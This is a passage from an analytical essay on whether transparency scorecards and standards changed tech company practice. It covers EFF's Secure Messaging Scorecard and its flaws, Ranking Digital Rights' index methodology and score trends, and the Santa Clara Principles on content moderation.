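News sites had no such rule, which makes them the better test, but the dates give little evidence that the tracker had much effect. EFF listed nine news sites that had moved to HTTPS. Four moved before Secure the News existed, beginning with Wired in April 2016. The other five, including the New York Times, moved in January 2017, the month after the launch. Converting a news site means fixing decades of archived pages with images and scripts from many other domains, so those five had probably done most of the work already, though the tracker might have hurried the final step.

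### The Secure Messaging Scorecard

EFF's second encryption scorecard covered messaging apps, email services and video-calling tools. EFF made it with Julia Angwin of the news organization ProPublica and Joseph Bonneau, a cryptographer then at Princeton. In a message to a cryptography mailing list on launch day, Bonneau (2014) said the main goals were to give users and journalists a simple guide and to offer established apps "reasonable carrots" to add security features, get audits and publish their code.

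In EFF's *Secure Messaging Scorecard* each tool could earn seven marks:

1. It encrypts messages on their way across the network.
2. It encrypts them end to end, so that only the people talking hold the keys and the provider cannot read what they write.
3. Users can verify that they are talking to the right person, even if someone has compromised the provider.
4. A thief who steals a user's keys cannot read past messages.
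5. The developer has published the source code.
6. The developer has documented the cryptography in detail.
7. An independent team has audited the tool in the past 12 months. A large company's internal audit team could count as independent.

EFF rated more than three dozen tools, and six earned every mark: ChatSecure, Cryptocat, Signal/RedPhone, Silent Phone, Silent Text and TextSecure. Apple's iMessage and FaceTime did best among the mass-market products, with five marks each. WhatsApp, Facebook's chat service and Snapchat had two each, according to Techlicious.

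### Products that changed afterwards

Telegram is the clearest named example. In November 2014 it had no mark for an audit, and Bonneau reported that the company did not dispute this. The log in EFF's *Secure Messaging Scorecard* (2016) shows that Telegram's "secret chats" had gained forward secrecy by 5 January 2015, and in February EFF credited the company with a code audit. Both changes filled gaps that EFF had pointed out to Telegram's users. But Telegram marketed itself as secure and already welcomed some outside scrutiny. A mailing list contributor signing as "tom" noted that it had paid $100,000 to someone who found a flaw.

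Wickr, another secure messaging app, had begun letting users verify their contacts' identities by the same January date, though it had probably started work on the feature earlier. The same contributor mentioned a security firm's public statement that Wickr already had such a check, and wondered whether the downloadable version lacked it. If it did, the scorecard may have hastened its release.

Many other changes to the scores were only corrections. Within ten days of the launch, EFF added marks for BlackBerry, Viber and the chat program Pidgin after learning of audits and features it had missed. EFF had initially listed the Chinese messaging service QQ as having no encryption, then gave it a mark for encryption in January 2015. It is unclear whether QQ had just introduced its system or EFF had just found out about it.

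The most impressive claim is about a company EFF did not name. Peter Eckersley, EFF's technology projects director, told O'Neill in *The fight over EFF's Secure Messaging Scorecard* that a "household name" company had taken a team off another project to audit its messaging product, and had found and fixed many problems. Eckersley said this soon after the launch, so the company had probably acted while EFF was still collecting its answers. That would be a change in practice in direct response to a scorecard. But the story is secondhand, from one of the scorecard's makers, and nobody can check it without the company's name.

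WhatsApp made the most consequential change of the period in April 2016, when it introduced end-to-end encryption by default. This came 17 months after its poor score, and by then WhatsApp also faced rivals with stronger encryption and the continuing effects of the Snowden disclosures, so the timing is weak evidence that the scorecard influenced the change.

### Full marks without security

Critics attacked the scorecard on the day it appeared. It gave Skype a mark for end-to-end encryption, although Snowden's documents showed that the NSA was collecting Skype calls. In a mailing list post titled *EFF Secure Messaging Scorecard*, Bonneau (2014) admitted that EFF had mostly taken developers "at their word" and called this a mistake. EFF removed Skype's mark within a week.

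The audit mark had a deeper problem, because a tool earned it for being audited, whatever the auditors found. Bonneau acknowledged that the chat service Subrosa had received a rather unfavourable audit but said that "it counts". Cryptocat earned all seven marks despite a history of serious flaws. Eckersley replied that audits are meant to find flaws and that Cryptocat had fixed them. That is a fair defence of Cryptocat, but a developer could earn the same mark without fixing the flaws.

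EFF had considered requiring developers to publish their audits, but Bonneau decided against it because a company that must publish the result has a reason to hire lenient auditors or hide things from them. The audit criterion was a sensible incentive for developers, but it gave users little information about whether a tool was safe.

In *A review of the EFF secure messaging scorecard* (2016), Australian security consultants Matt Jones and Daniel Hodson tested how reliable the marks were. They gave themselves 24 hours to review RetroShare, a messaging and file-sharing program with six of the seven marks, and found several serious flaws. One, in its video calling, let data sent from another computer corrupt the program's memory. RetroShare's developers replied within a day and, according to Help Net Security's *How the EFF was pushed to rethink its Secure Messaging Scorecard*, quickly fixed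 the problems.

RetroShare earned six of the seven marks, missing only the one for an audit. EFF had therefore identified the right weakness, but a reader who saw that score would have thought the program nearly perfect. Jones and Hodson then tested other tools on the list and found dangerous flaws in many, according to The Register's *EFF revises IM safety ratings after pen testers pop 'secure' tools* (2016). EFF told The Register that some criteria mattered more than others and that even meeting all seven "won't always guarantee security in practice".

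### A checklist that users took as advice

For *What is a Good Secure Messaging Tool?* (2017), Musiani and Ermoshina interviewed three EFF staff members about what had gone wrong. The coordinator of the planned second version said that EFF had meant the grid to show developers which boxes they still had to tick, "but it backfired" when users treated it as a guide to choosing an app. The coordinator worried most about people in countries such as Syria and Egypt, whose physical safety could depend on the choice. Two tools with five marks each looked equally safe, even if only one had end-to-end encryption. Some developers made matters worse by advertising their scores.

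Users had reason to treat the scorecard as more than a technical document, however. EFF had published it under the question "Which apps and tools actually keep your messages safe?", and the staff member in charge of the first version told Musiani and Ermoshina that it was for both audiences. EFF warned readers not to take the results as endorsements, but a table of marks under that question was bound to look like advice.

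Most users could not follow the scorecard's advice anyway. Abu-Salma, Sasse, Bonneau and colleagues (2017) interviewed 60 people about messaging tools and found that the vast majority did not understand end-to-end encryption. Musiani and Ermoshina report that the participants also did not understand forward secrecy or how to verify a contact. They thought that published code, documentation and audits, which earned three of EFF's seven marks, made a tool less secure, because they believed that security depends on keeping the design secret.

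EFF archived the scorecard in early August 2016. In *EFF secure messaging scorecard review*, Jones and Hodson (2016) called the scorecard "broken and quite frankly, dangerous" and noted that EFF archived it shortly after they presented their findings at a conference. Their work probably added to the pressure on EFF, although other experts had been making similar complaints for almost two years.

EFF planned a replacement that would sort tools into tiers with written explanations and leave the top tier empty because no existing tool was good enough. EFF also planned to stop accepting private emails as proof and to drop the audit criterion, since a proper audit of 40 tools would have taken a staff member a year. It never published the new version. In 2018 EFF said that the scorecard format "dangerously oversimplified" the subject, and that it had tried several times to write a new guide but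 could not describe popular apps consistently and completely for people with such different needs.

In January 2026 EFF launched *Encrypt It Already*, a campaign that asks Apple, Bluesky, Google, Meta, Ring and Telegram for specific features without scoring the companies. The companies have already promised some of these features, others exist but are off by default, and the rest would be new. Developers can still use the list to see what to build, and readers are less likely to mistake it than a scorecard for a verdict that an app is safe.

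In May Apple released an update that, together with Google's software, began to bring end-to-end encryption to messages between iPhones and Android phones. In *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*, Klosowski (2026) counted this as a success for the campaign but acknowledged that both companies had already promised the feature. The campaign did not give them the idea, though it may have added some pressure to deliver it.

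## A detailed index of company policies: Ranking Digital Rights

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) makes a far more detailed scorecard than any of EFF's. In 2022 it applied 58 indicators to 14 internet companies and 43 of their services, which produced tens of thousands of data points. A company can look up which disclosure would raise its score, and several say they have used the index this way. But campaigners have found the data hard to use, and RDR itself credits many of the gains it has recorded to new laws and investors.

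### From documents to a percentage

The indicators fall into three categories. Governance indicators cover how a company manages its effects on human rights, including whether senior managers oversee this work and whether the company assesses the risks of its products. Freedom of expression and information indicators cover the rules for removing posts and accounts, and how the company handles orders to censor content or, for telecom companies, to shut down networks. Privacy indicators cover what data the company collects, how it protects the data and who else receives it.

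Each indicator consists of one or more questions, which Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) calls elements. Researchers answer them using the company's public documents. Under RDR's *Methods & Standards*, full disclosure earns 100 points and partial disclosure 50. A company gets zero if the researchers find no disclosure, or if its documents address the subject but don't give users the requested information. If a question does not apply to a company, RDR leaves it out of the average.

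To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a company runs an email service and a chat app, and an indicator has six questions about government demands for user data.

| Does the company... | Email | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| explain how it handles demands from its own government? | 100 | 100 |
| explain how it handles demands from foreign governments? | 100 | 50 |
| say which laws it follows in responding? | 50 | 50 |
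| promise to challenge demands that are too broad? | 0 | 0 |
| give examples of how it applies the policy? | 0 | 0 |
| answer a question that concerns only telecom companies? | left out | left out |
| **Average of the five that apply** | **50** | **40** |

The company scores 45 on this indicator, the average of its two services' scores. If the company promised to challenge broad demands on both services, its score on this indicator would rise by 20 points to 65. Its total score would rise by only about a third of a point, because the total is the average of its scores on all indicators.

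RDR averages indicators, so a category with few of them, such as governance with 11 of the 58, counts for less in the total. In the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index*, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, scores 54 for freedom of expression, 46 for privacy and 11 for governance. The plain average of those three scores is 37, but ByteDance's total is 43.

Like EFF's stars, these points are mostly for disclosure. For example, RDR checks whether a company tells users that it has removed their posts, but does not judge which posts it should remove. RDR also reads the policies that apply in a company's home market, so a multinational can score well even if it tells customers abroad much less.

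### Feedback, deadlines and report cards

RDR shows companies their results at the fifth of seven stages. By then one team has collected the evidence, a second team has checked it, and RDR's staff have settled any differences and compared the answers across companies. Companies can reply in writing, and RDR often discusses the findings with them by phone or in a meeting. RDR then compares the answers across companies again and calculates the final scores.

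RDR also sets a cut-off date for each edition, tells companies about it well in advance, and ignores anything they publish later. If companies cared mainly about their scores, they would tend to publish just before the date, as SpiderOak and Amazon did before EFF's reports. In some of the best-known RDR cases, companies published just after it. YouTube published detailed figures on the videos it had removed shortly after RDR finished scoring its 2018 edition. The South African telecom company MTN published its first transparency report in November 2020, about two months too late for that year's index. These companies may still have been following RDR's criteria, but they were not hurrying to meet its deadline.

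After scoring, RDR publishes a report card for each company. Ranking Digital Rights' *Telecommunications companies* (2026), for example, lists changes the French company Orange had made since 2022, including new policies on advertising content and targeting. The cards have also recommended specific improvements. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Our Impact*, the Spanish telecom company Telefónica carried out all three of its 2019 card's recommendations, which concerned security, the handling of user data and transparency reporting. Etisalat of the United Arab Emirates and Ooredoo of Qatar published privacy policies by 2020, after their cards had noted for several years that they had none.

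These cases link a specific request to a specific response, as EFF's notice star did. *The politics of internet freedom rankings* (Lokot and Wijermars, 2023) describes RDR as a "coach" as well as a referee, because it tells companies how to improve instead of leaving that to other campaigners. The coaching probably makes the index more effective, but it also makes the evidence of its impact harder to interpret. RDR suggests a disclosure, gives the company points for making it and then counts the higher score as a sign of its own impact. A company can satisfy RDR by following the scorecard, whether or not its users benefit.

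### How many companies improved, and by how much

RDR usually sums up its record by counting the companies that improved.

| Edition | Companies rated | Improvement, by RDR's count |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 16 | first edition |
| 2017 | 22 | more than half of those rated in 2015 |
| 2018 | 22 | 17 of 22 |
| 2019 | 24 | 19 of 22 rated before |
| 2020 | 26 | most totals fell after RDR added criteria |
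| 2022, internet companies | 14 | 13 of 14 made some improvement |
| 2022, telecom companies | 12 | 12 of 12 made some improvement |
| 2025, internet companies | 14 | 10 of 13 rated before |
| 2026, telecom companies | 12 | 9 of 12 |

The counts differ in what they measure. Ranking Digital Rights' *10 Years of RDR* credits all 12 telecom companies with improvements in 2022, but Zhang's *Who made the biggest gains lost the most ground* reports that the scores of Orange, Telenor and Vodafone fell slightly that year. Both can be true because a company can improve one policy while its other disclosures get worse. Counting only companies whose total score rose, nine of the 12 improved.

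Even a higher total can mean very little. For the 2025 edition RDR kept the indicators it had used in 2022 and compared the answers question by question, which makes these changes unusually reliable. Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025) gives the following figures, among others:

| Company | Change in total score, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Baidu | +4.43 |
| Amazon | +1.17 |
| Yandex | +1.07 |
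| Kakao | +1.02 |
| Meta | +0.90 |
| Apple | -0.27 |
| VK | -2.08 |
| X | -14.62 |

The count of ten companies that improved and three that declined does not show how much each score changed. Amazon's gain over three years equals about two-thirds of the credit for a single indicator, but it counts the same as the gain by Alibaba, which improved more than any other company. X, formerly Twitter, lost the equivalent of full credit on about eight indicators, which is more than the five gains in the table combined, but it counts as only one of the three declines.

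A small change in the total can also hide a large change in practice. Between the two editions, Meta made end-to-end encryption the default on Messenger, which protects a huge number of conversations. Its disclosures about targeted advertising got slightly worse in the same period, and its total rose by less than one point. Readers who want to know what changed will learn far more from the individual answers than from the total.

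Scores are even harder to compare over longer periods. In 2020 RDR went from 35 indicators to 58, adding questions about algorithms and targeted advertising on which most companies did poorly. RDR's *2020 RDR Index methodology* acknowledges that the new method lowered most totals, with some of the largest falls at former leaders Google, Microsoft and Facebook. RDR also corrects old scores when it finds evidence it had missed or clarifies a rule. Telefónica's published total rose from 49 in 2020 to 57 in 2022, but Zhang put the gain at 5.98 points, presumably because RDR had rescored some of the earlier answers. Telefónica scored 57 again in 2026 because corrections to its score offset a decline in the transparency of its policies.

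Lokot and Wijermars found this problem across the seven internet freedom rankings they studied, most of which rate countries. The organisations keep adjusting their methods to follow a changing internet, while their publicity dwells on who has risen and who has fallen. RDR does better than most, because it documents its changes and publishes the data for every edition, so other researchers can redo the comparison. (Lokot had worked as a researcher for RDR.)

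They also criticise the rankings for defining internet freedom from a Western viewpoint, with much more attention to individual liberty than to social and economic rights. RDR ties its indicators to international human rights agreements, so they rest on more than one organisation's opinion. But RDR still decides which rights to score, and a company can't raise its score by improving anything else.

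### What company staff say about the index

The best evidence of RDR's influence comes from the summer of 2018, when an independent evaluator interviewed 12 company representatives. Eight said their companies had made changes to fit RDR's indicators better. Their answers do not establish how large the changes were, or whether the companies would have made them anyway.

The 12 interviewees were probably not typical. Companies that ignored RDR had little reason to talk to its evaluator, so the share of all rated companies that responded to the index may have been well below two-thirds. Interviewees may also have said what they thought the evaluator wanted to hear, since RDR would soon be scoring many of these companies again.

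RDR also reports that representatives of four companies outside the index said it had influenced them, or that they would probably use it in the next three years. Some of the four may not have changed anything, since this wording combines past effects with future plans. But if unrated companies were already adopting RDR's indicators, they would make a poor comparison group for rated ones.

MTN later gave more specific testimony, citing RDR as a key source of the standards it used for its first transparency report, which was also the first by any African telecom company. The rival explanations for EFF's results fit this case poorly, because Snowden's disclosures were seven years old by then and MTN had no African competitor's report to copy. MTN may have had other reasons to publish, but it probably would not have named RDR if the index had played no part.

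Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) interviewed staff at MTN, Telefónica and the Mexican company América Móvil for *Three Telecom Giants Take on Improved Human Rights Policies* (2023). América Móvil said RDR was a major inspiration for its first transparency report, and that seeing competitors' scores jump helped win support for changes inside the company. Telefónica used RDR's indicators as a blueprint for a website that explains its policies to customers. Its head of human rights, Carlo Manuel Drauth, said an accepted benchmark "always helps" when arguing internally for a new policy.

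Employees had told RDR's researchers much the same before the first index. But if the index works mainly by helping people who already want changes, those people are also the most likely to praise it. Some of the companies were also already inclined to act. Global Network Initiative's *2018 Corporate Accountability Index Highlights Good Practices by GNI Companies* (2018) reports that the telecom companies that had improved most, including Telefónica, were members of the initiative and so had agreed to independent assessment. RDR also chose the three companies for its article because they had improved, so their experience cannot show how often the index succeeds.

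MTN's first transparency report showed that Iran made by far the most government demands for user data. Ndiwalana's *Telcos hang up on multistakeholder accountability to facilitate government demands* reports that MTN later replaced it with a version that left out those figures. MTN argues that its 49% stake in the Iranian company gives it no influence over management decisions. In 2026 MTN came second among the 12 telecom companies, with a near-perfect score for explaining how it handles government demands for data. RDR had probably helped persuade MTN to start reporting, but MTN was still leaving out the country where its customers were most at risk.

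### Why campaigners found the data hard to use

RDR expects to persuade companies partly through their own staff, but it also wants journalists and campaigners to use the scores to embarrass poor performers. Lauren Kogen, a communication researcher at Temple University, interviewed 14 civil-society organisations to assess how well this was working, as part of an evaluation of the index.

In Ranking Digital Rights' *Using Data to Support Social Movements*, Kogen describes how advocacy groups could benefit from the index. Journalists often treat activists as biased, and data from a careful outside study make activists' claims more credible. The data can also save newsrooms the cost of finding evidence of misconduct. Because the index covers many subjects, children's rights groups and democracy groups can each use the results relevant to their cause.

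Most of the organisations said they wanted to use the data, but many did not know how. They were often small, with staff who already did several jobs each and could not become data analysts as well. Many asked RDR to present the results differently or to do the analysis for them. Kogen doubted that RDR could supply every story campaigners needed when they needed it, and recommended teaching them to make simple comparisons. For example, a group could look up one indicator, such as whether companies tell users when their terms of service change, and see which companies did best and worst.

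Kogen's article on the evaluation, *From Statistics to Stories* (2024), concludes that an index can help social movements only in certain circumstances. RDR has adopted Kogen's phrase "RDR Paradox" for the problem and has since set up a Research Lab with guidance and tools for outside researchers. Some campaigns and investors used the scores, but if most small groups could not, companies with poor scores had less public criticism to fear than RDR intended. EFF's messaging scorecard, by contrast, was easy to read but misleading.

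### Improvements with other causes

RDR's founder, Rebecca MacKinnon, told DW Akademie (2018) that many of that year's changes were "in direct response" to the previous year's evaluation. Her best example was content removal. In 2015 no company in the index published figures on the posts it had removed under its own rules, but by 2018 some did. RDR had asked for these figures from the start. However, platforms were also under growing pressure over hate speech and disinformation, which gave them another reason to show that they were removing posts.

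The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) put much stronger pressure on companies' privacy disclosures than RDR did. It took effect in May 2018 and required many of the disclosures that RDR was scoring. MacKinnon predicted that it would raise scores, and Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive summary* (2019) confirmed that new privacy rules in the EU and elsewhere had driven many companies to improve. RDR also found that few companies disclosed more about privacy than the law required. The improvement of 19 companies in 2019 is therefore weak evidence of what the index can achieve without a law that requires the same disclosures.

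In the 2025 results, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent improved more than any other internet companies, mainly by describing how they oversee human rights and privacy. RDR attributes these gains largely to the Chinese government's three-year crackdown on its technology industry and to pressure from international investors. The companies may have consulted RDR's indicators when they wrote their new policies, but RDR does not claim to have prompted the policies.

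The gains did not extend to the most sensitive subject, government demands. Ranking Digital Rights (2025) found that all three companies still disclosed nothing about demands for user data or for restrictions on content and accounts. It was also unclear how their new policies worked in practice.

### How X withdrew its disclosures

Elon Musk bought Twitter, once one of EFF's top scorers, in 2022, took it private and later renamed it X. The company got rid of its human rights team, stopped describing who oversaw human rights and published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023. It also removed many of the reports Twitter had published before the purchase. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025), X had the largest overall decline in the index's history.

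X published a new transparency report in September 2024, too late for RDR's August cut-off. A year later, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index* (2025) found transparency reports on X's website, but no evidence that its board or top executives oversaw human rights. RDR's score was slightly out of date when it appeared, but it was right about X's governance.

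Scorecards may have influenced Twitter before its decline, but the decline shows that their influence depended on conditions a new owner could remove. If an index works by helping staff who argue for human rights, it has little effect on a company that has dismissed them. A private company also has no public shareholders to file resolutions about its score. RDR has not rated internet companies since the 2025 result, so any effect of that result on X is unknown.

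### Telecom companies in 2026

The latest edition contains the clearest example of scores rising while companies disclosed less about the subjects that matter most to their users. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026) reports that nine of the 12 telecom companies improved and that the average score rose from 29 to 34 out of 100. Orange gained the most, nearly nine points. MTN and América Móvil rose from sixth and seventh in 2022 to second and third.

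Many of the largest gains were in governance. Etisalat, now called e&, raised its governance score by more than 20 points, and Axiata, Bharti Airtel and Ooredoo each gained at least ten. All 12 companies now say they carry out some kind of human rights or risk assessment. RDR suggests that the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive may have encouraged these changes, even at companies outside Europe, because it requires disclosures about board oversight and risk management. This is plausible, since companies improved most on the subjects the directive covers.

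Ranking Digital Rights' *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026) reports how many companies improved, but also that the companies were less open about network shutdowns and government censorship than four years earlier. Only MTN, Telefónica and Telenor said how many shutdown demands they had received. América Móvil gave more detail than before about how it handles government demands, but less about which authorities had ordered shutdowns. The need for such information was growing, as campaigners counted a record 313 shutdowns in 2025.

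Governance improved first because a company can describe a committee or an assessment without upsetting anyone, while publishing a government's shutdown orders may anger the authority that grants its licence. RDR averages scores for governance with scores for disclosing censorship, so a telecom company can climb the ranking through governance points, which are much easier to earn.

Telefónica, Vodafone and AT&T, the three highest-ranked companies in 2022, also became less transparent. RDR wonders whether voluntary disclosure has reached its limit. Several companies have also left the Global Network Initiative, whose assessors can examine practices that RDR cannot see. MTN had joined by 2022, and Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* of that year listed this among the recommendations that MTN had followed. MTN and Vodafone both left in 2024 or 2025, so a change that RDR had credited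 to its own advice lasted only a few years.

Telenor, which stayed in the initiative, shows how much a good policy can leave out. It is one of the few telecom companies that promise to resist improper government demands. Yet Ndiwalana reports that Telenor admitted in 2026 to giving Myanmar's military government the call logs and locations of suspected opponents after the 2021 coup. It admitted this only in response to legal action in Norway, where it is based.

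### New hosts and longer gaps between ratings

RDR has changed hosts twice in recent years. In January 2024 it moved from New America, a US think tank, to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks large companies on their social and environmental performance. The move led RDR to drop Yahoo, which had scored comparatively well, because Yahoo's private-equity ownership did not fit the new host's rules for selecting companies.

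In 2026 RDR became independent again, with the nonprofit Superbloom Design as its fiscal sponsor, handling its money and legal affairs. Ranking Digital Rights' *RDR embraces autonomy and community power* reports that funding cuts since early 2025 have crippled or closed many similar groups.

Ratings have become less frequent. RDR published an edition every year from 2017 to 2019 and introduced its new criteria in a 2020 edition. After 2022, internet companies waited three years for their next rating and telecom companies waited four. Longer gaps put less pressure on a company with a poor score. Employees pushing for changes have a weaker argument when the next rating is four years away than when it is due next spring, and the managers responsible may have left by then.

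Long gaps between rankings also let companies avoid the consequences of withdrawing information. X stopped publishing transparency reports in 2022, but RDR did not lower X's score until 2025. A company could take down a report after one cut-off date and restore it before the next without losing points.

The two telecom companies that credit RDR most warmly improved more slowly after the 2022 edition, which is consistent with weaker pressure. MTN gained 11.42 points between the 2020 and 2022 editions, then about eight over the next four years. América Móvil gained 8.47 points and then about nine over the same periods. Their average yearly gains fell by roughly half or more. Some slowing was likely anyway, because a company's first transparency report earns many points at once and later reports can't repeat that gain.

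The gaps also make it harder to tell what caused a change. Between the last two telecom editions, the EU introduced its reporting directive and then loosened it, several companies sold foreign operations, and the industry began adopting generative AI. Any of these could have changed what a company disclosed. RDR now plans quick "flash investigations" between its larger projects, but it intends them for companies it has not covered before, such as streaming, gaming and surveillance firms.

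## Asking companies to endorse a standard: the Santa Clara Principles

Rating companies takes money and staff, and RDR now goes years between editions. A cheaper approach is to write down what companies should do and ask them to endorse it publicly. The Santa Clara Principles are an example of this approach for content moderation, which means enforcing a platform's rules by removing posts and suspending accounts. Twelve large platforms had endorsed the principles by June 2019, but very few went on to implement them fully.

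### Numbers, notice and appeals

Four organisations wrote the principles: the ACLU Foundation of Northern California, the Center for Democracy & Technology, EFF and New America's Open Technology Institute (OTI). Four academic experts joined them. The group first met at a private workshop in Santa Clara, California, in February 2018 and published its text on 7 May. Raicu, Suzor and colleagues (2018), in *Santa Clara Principles 1.0*, set out three demands:

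1. Numbers. Companies should publish how many posts and accounts were flagged to them and how many they removed or suspended. They should break these figures down by the rule broken, the format of the content, the source of the flag and the location of the people involved.
2. Notice. Companies should tell each affected user what they removed, which clause it broke, how they found it and how to appeal. If a government flagged the content, the user should learn that too, unless the law forbids it.
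3. Appeal. Someone who took no part in the first decision should review it, consider any new information from the user and explain the result.

Unlike a ranking, a written standard doesn't name companies, score them or set a deadline. Each company decides whether to endorse it, and nobody checks the company's practices first. But any company can use a standard, including the many that no scorecard covers, and other groups can build ratings on it. EFF and OTI both built ratings on the Santa Clara Principles within about a year.

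### How EFF scored content removal

EFF (2018) published the next *Who Has Your Back* on 31 May, just over three weeks after the principles. This edition rated 16 platforms and app stores on how they handled content removal, rather than on how they handled government demands for user data. Apple's App Store, Google Play and YouTube earned all five stars, Facebook and Instagram earned one each, and the video sites Dailymotion and Vimeo earned none.

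In June 2019 EFF kept four of the five criteria, making some stricter. It dropped the fifth and added two new ones, including public support for the Santa Clara Principles.

| Criterion | Platforms with the star, 2018 | Platforms with the star, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Figures on governments' legal demands for removal | 10 | 10 |
| Figures on government requests that cite the platform's own rules | 8 | 9 |
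| Notice of every removal and suspension | 3 | 4 |
| Appeals against removals and suspensions | 10 | 11 |
| Limiting legal removals to the country concerned | 12 | not scored |
| Figures on appeals | not scored | 1 |
| Public support for the principles | not scored | 12 |

Only Reddit earned all six stars in 2019. GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the App Store missed only the star for publishing figures on appeals. EFF pointed out that 11 platforms had appeals policies but only four (Apple, Facebook, GitHub and Reddit) committed to full notice, so users of other platforms might never learn of a removal they had the right to appeal.

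The table makes the industry's progress look greater than it was. GitHub replaced Google+ on the list in 2019 and accounts for the whole increase in both notice and appeals. The other 15 platforms earned 29 stars on the four repeated criteria in 2018 and 30 in 2019. Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit and Snap gained five stars in total, while Google Play, Tumblr and YouTube lost four. Tumblr lost two stars because EFF now required separate figures for each service and each kind of request, which Tumblr's parent company did not publish.

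Companies also earned some stars for promises. In both years, Apple received credit for figures on government requests because it said it would start publishing them.

### What the twelve endorsements committed companies to

Cardozo and colleagues explained that the endorsement star "does not require the service provider to meet the principles". A short statement was enough to earn it. One sentence from Google earned the star for both Google Play and YouTube, and one from Facebook also covered Instagram, so the twelve endorsements came from ten statements.

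Nine of the ten supported only the "spirit" of the principles. LinkedIn, the tenth, grouped them with other industry initiatives it supported. Apple, Medium and Reddit called them a starting point for further discussion. Raicu and colleagues had used the same phrase, but for minimum standards they hoped to build on. EFF gave Tumblr the star before Tumblr had published its statement, even though EFF's rule was to count only public statements.

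Endorsement was by far the easiest of the six steps, since a company could do it without hiring a moderator or changing any software. Full notice takes what EFF called "a large, ongoing, potentially unpredictable commitment of resources", but both earned one star. A company that wanted a better score for the least effort would start with the endorsement, much as Apple and Dropbox had earned their first stars in 2011 by joining a coalition.

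The 2019 results suggest that several companies did that. Instagram earned the endorsement star and no other. Pinterest and the blogging service WordPress.com did not endorse the principles, but each earned three of the other five stars, and half of the endorsers earned fewer. Pinterest also gained more of the repeated stars than any other platform. A user choosing between platforms would have learned very little from knowing which ones had endorsed the principles.

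EFF reasonably argued for the star on the grounds that campaigners and sympathetic employees can hold a company to a public commitment. At the end of the year, EFF (2019) said it hoped that the companies' support "propels them to implementation". GitHub had said it was working to align its practices with the principles, and Reddit had said its new figures helped bring it into line with them. But these were two of the three highest scorers, and they may have endorsed the principles because they were already willing to act.

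Two years later, the hope had mostly failed. The *Santa Clara Principles Open Consultation Report* (2021), by EFF and the rest of the coalition behind the principles, found that only Reddit had implemented them in full. Even this may overstate Reddit's compliance, because the finding appears to rest on its six stars from EFF, whose criteria did not test everything in the principles. For example, the two stars for removal figures covered only government requests, while the principles cover every removal under a platform's rules. The coalition also wrote in its *Toolkit for Social Media Companies* that "very few platforms followed through on these commitments".

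### Three large platforms, principle by principle

OTI checked the companies much more closely for the first anniversary of the principles. *Assessing YouTube, Facebook and Twitter's Content Takedown Policies* (Singh, 2019) divided the principles into 31 recommendations and compared each with what the companies published and what they told OTI when asked.

| Principle | Recommendations | YouTube | Facebook | Twitter |
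|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 20 | 4 met, 3 partly | 0 met, 2 partly | 2 met, 2 partly |
| Notice | 7 | 5 met | 4 met, 1 partly | 4 met |
| Appeal | 4 | 4 met | 3 met | 3 met, 1 partly |

The companies did worst on numbers, although all three had begun publishing removal figures in the previous year. No recommendation on numbers was fully met by all three. Twitter counted the accounts that users had reported but not the individual tweets it removed. Facebook published its own measures, such as the estimated share of views that went to rule-breaking posts. Singh thought these measures could usefully supplement basic totals but not replace them, because nobody could compare the measures across companies.

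The main gap in notices to users was in explaining how the company had found their post. This explanation was becoming more important as software took over detection. YouTube reported that automated tools had flagged about 6.2 million of the videos it removed, a majority of the total.

The companies came closest to the standard on appeals. Facebook did not let users submit new information, because it deliberately kept its reviewers from seeing anything outside the original post. Twitter normally sent appeals to a different team, but could not guarantee this when a case needed rare language skills or specialist knowledge.

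EFF judged the same platforms more harshly a month later, giving Facebook no star for appeals and YouTube none for notice. The two assessments are compatible because a platform could have a good appeals process and still deny it to some users. Singh looked mainly at what a notice or an appeal included, while EFF asked whether the company promised one for every removal.

### What the platforms would have done anyway

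Some of the most important changes came before the principles were published in May 2018. In April, YouTube published its first figures on videos it had removed under its own rules, and Facebook released the detailed guidelines its moderators used and began to let users appeal the removal of individual posts. Facebook published its first removal figures in May, too soon for the principles to have prompted them. Of the three companies' first removal reports, only Twitter's, in December, came late enough for the principles to have influenced it, and Twitter had already started publishing some of this information by the end of May.

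Earlier campaigning could have influenced these steps. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) had been scoring companies on such disclosures since 2015, and its *Policing speech* found that Facebook, Twitter and Oath (Tumblr's parent) had already improved what they told users about removals. But the average score for notifying users was only 22%.

The companies were also under heavy political pressure. After terrorist attacks in London in 2017, the British prime minister and the French president threatened platforms with steep fines for leaving extremist material up. According to the Cato Institute, a US think tank, Google soon said it would hire more moderators and use more software to find such videos. Germany's law on illegal posts, passed the same year, included its own reporting requirements. In 2019, after a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, used Facebook to livestream an attack on Muslims,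 Australia introduced fines of up to 10% of annual revenue and possible jail terms for executives.

Most of this pressure was on companies to remove more content, and faster. It gave them a good reason to publish large removal totals, which showed politicians that they were acting, but much less reason to notify the people whose posts they removed or to hear their appeals. Changes in notice and appeals are therefore better evidence of the campaigners' influence.

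Facebook is the best case. In May 2018 it promised notice and appeals only for posts it removed for nudity or sexual activity, hate speech or graphic violence. Later that year a coalition including several of the principles' authors wrote an open letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, demanding appeals for every category. By June 2019 Facebook offered appeals for what it called "the vast majority of violation types" and generally notified users when it removed their posts. EFF and its partners later described the letter as a partial success.

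Facebook might have extended its new appeals system without the letter, but the change matched what the campaigners had asked for. Publicly demanding that one company fix a specific failing seems to have worked. This is more like a scorecard's criticism than an invitation to endorse a general standard.

### The second edition

The coalition published a new version of the principles in December 2021. A small and mainly American group had written the first, and activists in other countries had pointed out that platforms gave users in some countries far less help than users in others. Platforms had also begun to do more than remove posts, for instance by "downranking" them so that fewer people saw them. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, companies sent many moderators home and relied more on software, and some suspended appeals altogether.

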